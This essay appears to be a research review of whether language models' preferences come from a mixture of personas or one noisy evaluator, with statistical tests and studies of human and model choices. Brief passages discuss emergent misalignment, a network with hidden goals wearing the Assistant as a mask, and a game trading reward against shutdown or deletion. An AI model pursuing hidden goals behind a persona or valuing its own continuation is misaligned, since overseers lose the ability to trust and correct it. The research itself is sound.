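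The idea of a model that contains many characters became popular through *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Janus argued that a base model such as GPT-3 is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with a goal, which is what many writers on AI safety had assumed a powerful AI would be. Janus called the characters in the model's text "simulacra". The model relates to them roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. A student who fails an exam obeys the laws of physics throughout, but the failure is the student's and not a failure of those laws. Similarly, a model can write a character who wants something without wanting it itself, and it can write another who wants the opposite.

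On this view, the question "What does GPT-3 prefer?" is badly posed unless it specifies a character. Janus also warned that the prompt does not fix the character permanently. Each new word changes the text the model continues from, so the character can change too.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop the idea for chatbots. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor whose role isn't fixed in advance. The chatbot maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others, and each reply narrows the range. They call this a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them.

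Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They suggest that a chatbot's character is similarly unsettled, but avoid claiming that the network contains explicit representations of the characters. They also say that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. However, their argument is about base models, and they consider it unclear how well this account holds after further training.

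Marks and colleagues extend the mixture of personas to trained assistants, crediting janus and Shanahan, among others, with the underlying ideas. In the persona selection model, a base model has a probability distribution over the character of the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training works like evidence, so training the model to give a certain reply shifts probability toward the versions of the Assistant that would have given it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in general.

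They don't claim that the Assistant is coherent across contexts, that the model always stays in character or portrays the Assistant accurately, or that the Assistant's traits explain everything a chat model does. Post-training narrows the distribution of personas but doesn't reduce it to a single one, so chance and context can still affect which version of the Assistant appears.

Two views of the network behind the characters differ on the last of these questions. In one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, so all the goals in its output belong to characters. In the other, it is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to detect boredom and switch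 to a livelier persona. The switching would then serve a goal that none of the personas has.

If the operating-system view is right, there are no preferences behind the personas. But if the network has aims of its own, a single set of preferences could produce choices that seem to come from a mixture of personas, much as one actor with a private agenda can play several parts.

In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message offering the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant writing a script to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it tended to favour the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave both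 outcomes about even odds. Claude was finishing the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice. This evidence does not settle the question, because the network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters it writes.

### One Assistant with inconsistent values

The persona selection model does not imply the persona-mixture account. Post-training could give one version of the Assistant a weight close to 1 in the mixture formula, and that version could have contradictory values. No ranking would then fit all of its choices.

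Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case involving a fact rather than a preference. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that this was correct. It then answered that it was incorrect, but immediately apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model is portraying a single Assistant, and has learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says "No" to very simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, though one could also describe the exchange as two personas interrupting each other. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. Similarly, an Assistant that had learned to protect the young, defer to the old and treat everyone equally might contradict itself about whom to save.

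Researchers disagree about how much of the mixture remains after post-training, which is a central question for the account. Marks and colleagues think a distribution over Assistants remains. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training is meant to produce a single voice, and that the resulting personality depends little on context.

Kang and colleagues compared base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with the chat versions of the same models, using five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the chat models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well. This suggests that post-training removes much of the variety of human speakers. The evidence about values is indirect, though, because characters with different values could share the same polite style.

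*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) measured values more directly, by comparing the answers of six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with those of people. Under standard prompts, a model's repeated answers did not resemble those of a population of different people. When the prompt told the model to answer as someone who emphasises a particular value, the averages and the correlations between values came close to the human ones. The models could evidently simulate people with distinct values, but did so only when told to. A mixture of personas unlike any human population could still have been present under the standard prompts, but the result is a reason not to infer a mixture just because a model can adopt many personas.

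### What makes a cluster of answers a persona

Personas are easy to invent after seeing the answers. Three personas would explain the cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom to sacrifice among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. The first respects age and spares the old woman, the second loves sport and spares the athlete, and the third values business and spares the executive. If each has a weight of one third and ranks the other two people in the right order, together they reproduce the cycle. Someone could invent equally plausible personas if all the choices went the other way.

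A single noisy evaluator can also be described as a mixture of personas. In Thurstone's model, drawing a random utility for every outcome gives a complete ranking, which a researcher could call a persona. A Thurstone model therefore has the same win rates as a mixture of very many consistent rankings. The persona-mixture account differs from the noisy-evaluator account only if it involves a modest number of personas that keep their preferences from one question to the next.

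Patterns inside the network that match personas don't establish a mixture either, because a network can represent the difference between two kinds of text without containing two characters. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) examined 1,652 pieces of human-written advice labeled with personas such as Healer, Stoic and Doomer. The language model Olmo 3 7B's activations differed in sensible ways as it processed them. For instance, its activations on Doomer advice resembled its representations of a narcissist and a provocateur. The paper describes these patterns as exploratory and cautions that they are not evidence of five natural clusters or of a mechanism that selects personas.

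Researchers can avoid inventing personas to explain the results by defining them before the experiment. Gilg and colleagues wrote 15 persona prompts, fitted utilities to each persona's choices among the same 500 tasks, and treated personas as redundant if their utilities correlated above 0.75. This gives a measurable test of whether two personas differ, but it doesn't establish that the model adopts any of them without a persona prompt.

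To show that a persona is responsible for some of a model's answers, a researcher would have to predict choices that weren't used to define the persona. If a sports lover is responsible for some of GPT-OSS 20B's answers, then in conversations where the model spares the athlete, it should also be more likely than usual to choose football tickets over a night at the theatre. Mentioning sport earlier in the conversation should make both choices more common without changing the sports lover's own ranking. If the two choices were unrelated, the sports lover persona would explain only the choice to spare the athlete.

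## What repeated choices between pairs can reveal

Most data on language models' preferences consist of win rates for pairs of outcomes. Two conditions on these win rates help compare the accounts. Win rates from a noisy evaluator of the kind Thurstone described must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, while those from a fixed mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality.

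### Two conditions on win rates

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cycles among the majority choices, so the three equally likely personas whose pooled choices form a cycle violate it.

The triangle inequality is

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

To see why a mixture must satisfy this inequality, start with one persona that makes no errors, so each probability is 0 or 1. If the persona prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it lacks either of the first two preferences, the left side is still at most 1. A mixture's win rates are weighted averages of its personas' choices, so its left side is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most 1. This argument works only if the persona weights are the same for all three questions.

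Three sets of win rates show how the conditions differ. The first comes from the Thurstone evaluator with mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second comes from the three personas.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.92 | Holds | 0.6 (holds) |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fails | 1 (holds) |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | Holds | 1.2 (fails) |

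The last row looks like the choices of a slightly erratic chooser with the ranking A, B, C, but no fixed mixture of consistent personas can produce it. In such a mixture, personas that prefer B to A would have a total weight of 0.1, and so would personas that prefer C to B. Any consistent persona that prefers C to A must have at least one of those two preferences, so the total weight of these personas would be at most 0.2. A would therefore beat C in at least 80% of trials.

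A Thurstone evaluator with independent draws can't produce these win rates either, since it would choose A over C in at least 90% of trials. The rates could come from a single evaluator that makes more errors on some pairs than its utilities predict, perhaps because A and C are hard to compare, or from personas whose weights change with the question. A violation of the triangle inequality is therefore evidence against the simple versions of both accounts.

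Satisfying weak stochastic transitivity or the triangle inequality is weak evidence when there are only three outcomes, because three win rates picked at random would satisfy the first condition 75% of the time and the second 67% of the time. Both conditions become much stricter as outcomes are added. With five outcomes, random win rates would satisfy the first only 12% of the time and the second 5% of the time, according to Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*.

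An indecisive model satisfies the triangle inequality no matter how many outcomes there are. If every win rate lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the left side is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A model that guesses will therefore look like a mixture of consistent rankings.

With up to five outcomes, any win rates that satisfy every triangle inequality can come from a mixture of consistent rankings. With six or more, they may not, so researchers have to check directly whether some set of weights on the possible rankings reproduces the win rates. The "mixture condition" below means that such weights exist.

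### Why a noisy evaluator also passes as a mixture

The Thurstone evaluator in the table satisfies the triangle inequality because its random utilities produce the same win rates as a mixture of rankings. Each ranking's weight is the probability that the drawn utilities put the options in that order. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied this connection between random utilities and random rankings in 1960.

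For the evaluator in the table, the ranking A > B > C has a probability of about 54%. The rankings A > C > B and B > A > C have 19% each, B > C > A and C > A > B have 3% each, and C > B > A has 2%. Six personas that had these rankings and weights and never made an error would have exactly the same win rates as the single evaluator, so more trials would not help to tell the mixture from the evaluator.

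A mixture of personas can reproduce a Thurstone evaluator's win rates, but no Thurstone evaluator can produce the three personas' cycle. A clear cycle in the win rates is therefore evidence against the evaluator. Win rates that satisfy the triangle inequality do not favour the mixture, because both models satisfy it.

The disagreement is about whether a few rankings persist from one question to the next, and we can't determine from win rates whether two answers came from the same ranking.

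### The debate over human choices

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for decades. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles using five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble had a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble appeared on a card with the prize written as a number and the chance shown only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close, but the better chance when the difference was large.

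Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose early choices fitted this pattern. They then judged each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the last gamble over the first in 85%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged the violation statistically significant for five of them.

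Tversky's explanation fits neither the mixture of personas nor the single noisy evaluator. A person who follows his rule compares the gambles' features instead of giving each gamble a utility, so their choices can form a cycle even though they choose in one stable way and make no errors. A language model's choices could also form a cycle in this way if its valuation of an outcome depended on the alternative it was paired with.

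Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that people like Tversky's students might have preferences that are consistent at any given moment but change over time. In their example, an academic advisor teaches in three buildings and always meets a student at the place nearest to where she is teaching that day. Over many weeks her choices form a cycle, although each day she ranks the places consistently by distance. The three researchers therefore recommend testing the triangle inequality instead of weak stochastic transitivity.

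The choices of Tversky's student with the clear cycle also violate the triangle inequality. For the first, third and fifth gambles, the left side is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But Regenwetter and colleagues found that, with only 20 answers per pair, deviations as large as this student's would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the condition held. Only one of Tversky's eight students showed a statistically significant violation.

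They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two significantly violated the mixture condition, both from the same student. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of randomly chosen violations, so a weak test probably doesn't explain why they found so few.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences was thin but objected to the method. Suppose someone answers three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she prefers the reverse of each. Her choices are intransitive in every round. Overall, she chooses A over B at a rate of 0.66, B over C at 0.66 and A over C at 0.34, so the left side of the triangle inequality is 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. The test would therefore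 wrongly classify her choices as a mixture of consistent rankings.

Birnbaum's remedy is to ask the same person each question at least twice in a round. He assumes that her true preference stays the same within the round and that she makes an independent error on each answer with probability e. Her two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers can then use the error rate to estimate how often each true preference occurs.

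He applied this to 327 people who had twice chosen between the same two gambles. If their two answers had been independent, about 143 people would have picked the safer gamble both times, but 181 did. The data fitted much better with a model in which each person has a stable preference but sometimes chooses against it by mistake. Under that model, an estimated 72% of people truly preferred the safer gamble, and the error rate was 12%. People chose the safer gamble about 66% of the time overall, and that figure alone could not have separated the share who preferred it from the error rate.

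Researchers continued to disagree about whether a single person's answers are independent. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students in the 2011 replication, answers from nearby rounds were more alike than answers from distant ones, as they would be if preferences drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Reply* that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and reported that the students' data passed an established test.

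Researchers can make a language model's answers independent by starting a new conversation for each question, but this discards the information that Birnbaum's method needs. If they instead repeat questions in one conversation, the model may copy its earlier answers. Birnbaum's participants answered other questions between repetitions, which made their earlier choices harder to remember, but a language model can still read its earlier answers no matter how many questions come in between.

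### Llama models choosing between gambles

Song and colleagues applied both conditions to ten language models: the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion. They used five sets of five gambles, drawn from Tversky and from a later human study. They wrote each question in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a plain number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign.

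Five gambles make 20 questions when each pair appears in both orders. Each model answered every question ten times with different random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers. Each question was a fresh prompt, so no answer could affect another. When the base models could write freely, some contradicted themselves or listed several choices, so the researchers ended the final version of the prompt with "I choose Gamble" and let the models generate only one more token.

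For every combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The first compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allowed any win rates, and the second compared the mixture condition with that same model. They counted a factor below 0.316 as a violation and one above 3.16 as substantial support.

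Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors indicated a violation, ten of the mixture condition and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat models, including seven from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. Six of the 11 occurred when the question used percentages and dollar signs. In most cases the mixture condition had a higher Bayes factor than weak stochastic transitivity, and Llama 3 70B Instruct was the only model for which this was not generally true.

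A model that guessed would also produce this result, so it is weak evidence for the persona-mixture account. The model's win rates would all be close to 0.5, and such rates easily satisfy the triangle inequality. Because only 5% of possible win rates meet the mixture condition, the Bayes factor for meeting it this clearly would be close to 1/0.05, or 20. The factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1, since majorities formed by guessing fit a ranking no more often than chance. A model that always answered "1" would have the same scores as one that guessed, because each gamble would win exactly half the time after the two orders were pooled.

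This could explain why the base models' choices favoured the mixture condition so consistently. If post-training made the chat models more decisive, it may also explain why only they violated the condition. Song and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the violations but say they cannot establish how.

Even if none of the models guessed, a good fit would not be evidence of personas, because a Thurstone evaluator also satisfies the mixture condition. That condition allows any weights on the 120 possible rankings of five gambles. The models are also old (Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024), and they had to choose without writing out any reasoning.

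### Fitting a few rankings to the win rates

The case for a mixture would be stronger if a few rankings predicted choices better than one noisy ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this with a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores for the items and its own chance of answering at random. They divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four of them and predicted the win rates in the fifth. In most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The improvements were largest for the Moral Machine dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes.

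The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied with the model and the subject. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, one ranking, which favored children and pregnant women, was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B, while GPT-OSS 20B required the equivalent of about four. Gemma 4 31B's judgments of jokes required about three. If Gemma has a fixed group of personas, they must therefore agree about whom to save even though they disagree about which jokes are funny.

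The results for factual questions are harder to explain with personas that have different values. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of American cities by population, and more than four to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's comparisons of half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. If they are right, similar confusion about particular people or jokes could make a model appear to have several sets of values.

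The estimates near five rankings are also uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The method does not account for wording or order, so one of its rankings could reflect a habit of answering one version of the prompt differently. The single evaluator has equal noise for every item, as in the researchers' test of strong transitivity, so an evaluator whose noise varied between items might close some of the gap.

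### Choices at temperature 0

Lowering the temperature gives a sharper test of one version of the single-evaluator account, in which the model answers immediately and random sampling is the only source of noise. In this version, the outcome with the higher utility has the more probable label, so at temperature 0 the model always picks it and its choices cannot cycle.

A mixture can still cycle at temperature 0, as the example of the three pooled personas showed, so a cycle there would count against an evaluator whose only noise is sampling. But a mixture won't cycle if one persona has more than half the weight, so finding no cycles wouldn't count against a mixture.

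The test has to account for a habit of choosing the option listed first, which can make a model's choices form a cycle even when its utilities are consistent. Suppose a model values C slightly more than B and B slightly more than A. If A is listed before B and B before C, the habit may lead the model to choose A over B and B over C. But the gap between A and C is larger, so the model may still choose C over A when A is listed first. Researchers can rule out a constant habit as the cause by counting only cycles in which the model chooses the same option from each pair in both orders.

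The test also works poorly for reasoning models. At temperature 0, the model writes one chain of reasoning for each question, which may lead it to overvalue or undervalue an outcome. So an evaluator like the one in the table, which forms a cycle about 10% of the time when asked each question once, could form cycles at temperature 0 too.

A researcher who can read the label probabilities doesn't need to lower the temperature, because the label with a probability above one half is the one the model would choose at temperature 0. *Do large language models rank moral values?* reports these probabilities for five newer models, all without reasoning: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models judged which of two acts was morally worse, such as cheating strangers at cards or swerving to run over a squirrel. Each set of questions compared seven acts,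 one for each of seven moral principles. Each model had 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers to the 21 questions fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so only 0.24% of the time. In the other 24 sets, the more probable answers contained at least one cycle, so the models would have chosen in cycles at temperature 0. GPT-5.2's answers fitted a ranking most often, in 10 of its 12 sets.

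The 24 sets with cycles are evidence against an evaluator whose only noise is sampling, but they give little support to a fixed mixture of personas. Only 13 of the 60 sets met the mixture condition, so at least 11 of the 24 fit neither account. A habit of choosing whichever act came first could explain some of them, because the study tested each order separately.

The mixture condition is also very strict when the probabilities are exact. If a model chose A over B and B over C with probability 0.999, and A over C with probability 0.99, it would clearly have a ranking, but the left side of the triangle inequality would be 1.008, above the limit of 1. Twenty sampled answers per pair, as in the Llama experiment, are too few to detect such a small excess. The higher rate of violations is therefore not good evidence that newer models are less consistent than older ones.

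When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models met both conditions, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture condition in every individual set. Averaging makes that condition easier to meet because it tends to move win rates towards the middle, and if every set meets the condition, the average must meet it too.

Averaging across wordings can also create a cycle that appears under none of them. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 under one wording, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 under another. The first wording fits the ranking A, B, C and the second fits B, C, A. But the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This cycle would look like a mixture of personas even if the model had a single ranking under each wording.

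## Reversals and wording effects that strain both accounts

A model that prefers a pet parrot to a kayak should still prefer the parrot if the parrot becomes healthier and the kayak stays the same. If it then chooses the kayak, its choices probably form a cycle, because it would presumably choose the healthier parrot over the ordinary one. Improving an outcome in small steps is a good way to look for such reversals, since it is usually clear how the steps should rank.

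### The ladder experiment

Ajayi and colleagues tested models with sequences of outcomes that they call value ladders. They took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. In one ladder, "A human is happy for ten minutes" is the fourth of seven steps, which range from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

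GPT-5.5 then checked the 146 ladders, of which 100 stayed in the study. A ladder stayed if GPT-5.5 picked the better of two steps at least 95% of the time, put all seven steps in the intended order, and raised no strong objection to how the steps differed.

The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning either on or off. When a model compared two steps of the same ladder, it chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had each model compare every step with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder, asking about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. Each ladder and fixed outcome gave a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per configuration. If a model is coherent, a curve should never fall as the steps improve, but on average only 59.5% of the curves met this condition.

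In one case, the chat model GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared each step of the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death. It chose human happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 |
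| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle model did best in both conditions. These results fit a single evaluator that makes fewer errors when it reasons, but not the claim that coherence simply grows with model size. However, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on, and Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more variable errors on questions that have correct answers.

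### Why the simple accounts rule out reversals

Suppose that every persona in a mixture prefers step 5 to step 4 and makes no errors. Any persona that chooses step 4 over an alligator must also choose step 5 over the alligator. The win rate is the total weight of the personas that choose the ladder step, so with fixed weights it can't fall between step 4 and step 5. Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't change this, because it pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 without reversing their order.

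If some personas prefer step 4 to step 5, the triangle inequality limits how far the win rate can fall:

P(4 over X) − P(5 over X) ≤ P(4 over 5),

where X is the fixed outcome. If personas with a total weight of 3% prefer step 4, the win rate can fall by at most three percentage points.

A single evaluator with constant noise cannot produce a reversal either. If step 5 has a higher mean utility than step 4 and the noise is the same for both, step 5 must win more often against the same alligator.

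With unequal noise, the evaluator can produce some reversals. If the alligator has a mean utility of 0 and step 4 a mean of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, step 4 beats the alligator 76% of the time. If step 5 has a mean of 0.6 but a standard deviation of 1, it beats the alligator only 70% of the time. But this evaluator would choose step 5 over step 4 in only 54% of direct comparisons, far below the models' average of 97.3%. Under moderate transitivity, if step 5 beats step 4 in 97% of trials and step 4 beats the alligator in 80%, step 5 must beat the alligator in more than 80%.

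These limits apply to a model's underlying probabilities, which temperature 0 hides. If a model answers immediately at temperature 0, its win rate can drop from 1 to 0 when the underlying probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.495. Personas with a total weight of 1% could cause that drop if they preferred the lower step. Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models choose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 would produce such win rates even if the preferences were weak. Label probabilities would show how large the reversals are.

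Each account needs an additional assumption about wording to explain larger reversals. The fourth step of the happiness ladder is seven words long, while the steps around it are much longer and more detailed. A single evaluator might value a detailed description more highly, and so value mild happiness above ordinary happiness when it sees each one beside an alligator. It could still rank the two correctly when it sees them together, because the difference in intensity is then obvious.

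On the persona-mixture account, the wording would change the persona weights instead. A sentence about someone's most treasured moments might favour a persona that cares mainly about people, while a plainer sentence might favour an animal lover. This explanation could fit almost any result, as could any mixture whose weights depend on the options. Researchers could test it by following each ladder question with an unrelated choice between helping people and helping animals. If the wording had changed the persona, it should affect that choice too.

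Some ladders may also vary more than one property. When GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. Still, bad ladder design can't explain a cycle in which a model itself chooses step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the alligator and the alligator over step 5.

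### Does uneven incoherence rule out noise?

The scores varied widely by topic. With reasoning off, the average share of curves that never fell was 68% for life and species but 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning on, the figures were 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noisy preferences would spread incoherence evenly across topics, and suggest instead that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data.

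However, noise causes more errors when utilities are close, so even constant noise would affect topics unequally. Suppose a single evaluator's utility for every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, and it values the fixed outcome the same as step 4. It compares the fixed outcome with each of the seven steps once. If neighbouring steps differ in mean utility by 1, its answers contain no reversal in 92% of cases, compared with 13% if they differ by 0.1. That gap is larger than the one between "life and species" and "personal freedom", although the noise is identical. If the fixed outcome were much better than all seven steps, the evaluator would choose it every time, and the flat curve would count as coherent.

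The most extreme topics are also based on few ladders. Life and species has four, personal freedom has three, and religion, another topic with low scores, has one. The training-data explanation may still be right, and it would suit the persona-mixture account, since personas drawn from people who disagree about religion should disagree about it too. To test it against noise, researchers would need to compare topics matched for how close their utilities are.

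### What the base model's score means

The lowest score, 10.1%, came from GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study. In slides about the work, Ajayi and colleagues present this as strong evidence that a base model combines many personas.

A mixture of personas doesn't by itself predict a low score. If the personas all prefer more happiness to less and their weights are fixed, none of the curves should fall. The slides' interpretation therefore requires the weights to change with the wording. Such a change is plausible for a base model, which treats every sentence as evidence about who is writing, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

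The method of scoring offers a simpler explanation. The researchers counted the answers of the other 15 configurations but used log-probabilities for the base model, so its curves could register very small differences. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing the ladder step over the fixed outcome are

0.40, 0.44, 0.43, 0.49, 0.53, 0.56, 0.60.

This curve fails the test because it drops from 0.44 to 0.43. But if the same model answered immediately at temperature 0, with no bias towards either position, its win rates would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and it would pass.

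Other measures in the study suggest that the base model's curves followed the ladders fairly well. Isotonic regression finds the closest fit to the data that never reverses direction. For the base model, this fit accounted for 96.4% of the variation on average, the second-highest figure among the 16 configurations. It would account for 99.8% in the example above.

The paper's supplement instead describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, noting that the isotonic measure uses whichever fits better, a rising curve or a falling one. This conflicts with the Jonckheere–Terpstra result in the same table, which tests only for rising trends and was significant for 87.4% of the base model's curves. Small dips in mostly rising curves would explain all three figures.

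Claude Opus 4.6 may have benefited from the opposite effect. It had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average win rates were nearly flat across the steps, and it had the smallest share of significant rising trends, 58.0%. Some of its curves probably passed because the fixed outcome always won or always lost, which is weak evidence about whether the model responded coherently to the steps.

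### The order of the options

Many models favour one position in the prompt. *DIAL* (2026), which studies language models as judges of text, represents this habit by adding one number, b, to the Bradley–Terry model. If option x comes first,

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y) + b))),

and if x comes second, b is subtracted instead. A positive b means that the judge favours whatever comes first. Researchers can estimate b separately from the scores if they vary the order.

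Suppose b is 1 and the parrot's score is 0.5 higher than the kayak's. The model chooses the parrot 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If the parrot's score is 3 higher, the figures are 98% and 88%. Order should therefore matter most when the options are close in value, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it does.

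The single-evaluator account can explain order effects with one extra parameter. Personas don't add much here, because a persona that loves parrots has no reason to prefer whatever the prompt lists first. But the effect varies from model to model. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found that position affected choices in all 18 configurations that had enough usable data. Ten favoured position A and eight favoured the other position, with the bias ranging from 11 percentage points against A to 16 in its favour.

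Researchers disagree about whether such habits come from an option's position or its label. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites evidence that the label matters more, including a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers randomised the order of the options. Other studies it cites found that models favoured the most recent option. The answer affects how to remove the bias, because swapping two outcomes without moving the labels changes both the position and the label of each outcome.

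In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the models chose between investments much like a textbook rational agent, but they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the label or position changed. An evaluator with a fixed bias toward certain labels or positions would do the same.

But a fixed order habit can't explain the ladder reversals, because the win rate still rises with the utility of the ladder step when researchers average over both orders. To explain them, the habit would have to strengthen or weaken from one step to the next.

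### Preferences built by the question

Both accounts assume that a model has utilities before anyone asks about them, either in one evaluator or in several personas. On a rival view, the model constructs its preferences in response to the question, so the form of the question partly determines them. The utility of an outcome o would then depend on the question q, written U(o, q), and there might be no single U(o) behind the answers.

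Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend a version of this view in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the rating scale, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

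The models also judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Their ratings depended on whether they compared the two letters or rated each alone, and on whether they had to give reasons first. Telling them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. The persona-mixture account can easily explain an effect of role, but less easily an effect of reversing the rating scale.

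Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. Its answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale that forced a preference, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a product of how the question is asked.

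The result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o strongly favours some countries, but it doesn't rule out a weak preference. A single evaluator might answer "No preference" whenever two utilities were close, yet still lean one way when it had to choose. Post-training may also have taught the Assistant to say that all lives are equal. In either case, the neutral option would hide a ranking that the forced choice reveals.

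Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models for stable preferences using a game in which the models chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version instead offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers took 50 samples at each level. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, they classified five as coherent trade-offs and 26 as showing no trade-off. They described the pattern of change as unstable in 22 and concluded that current models lack unified preferences.

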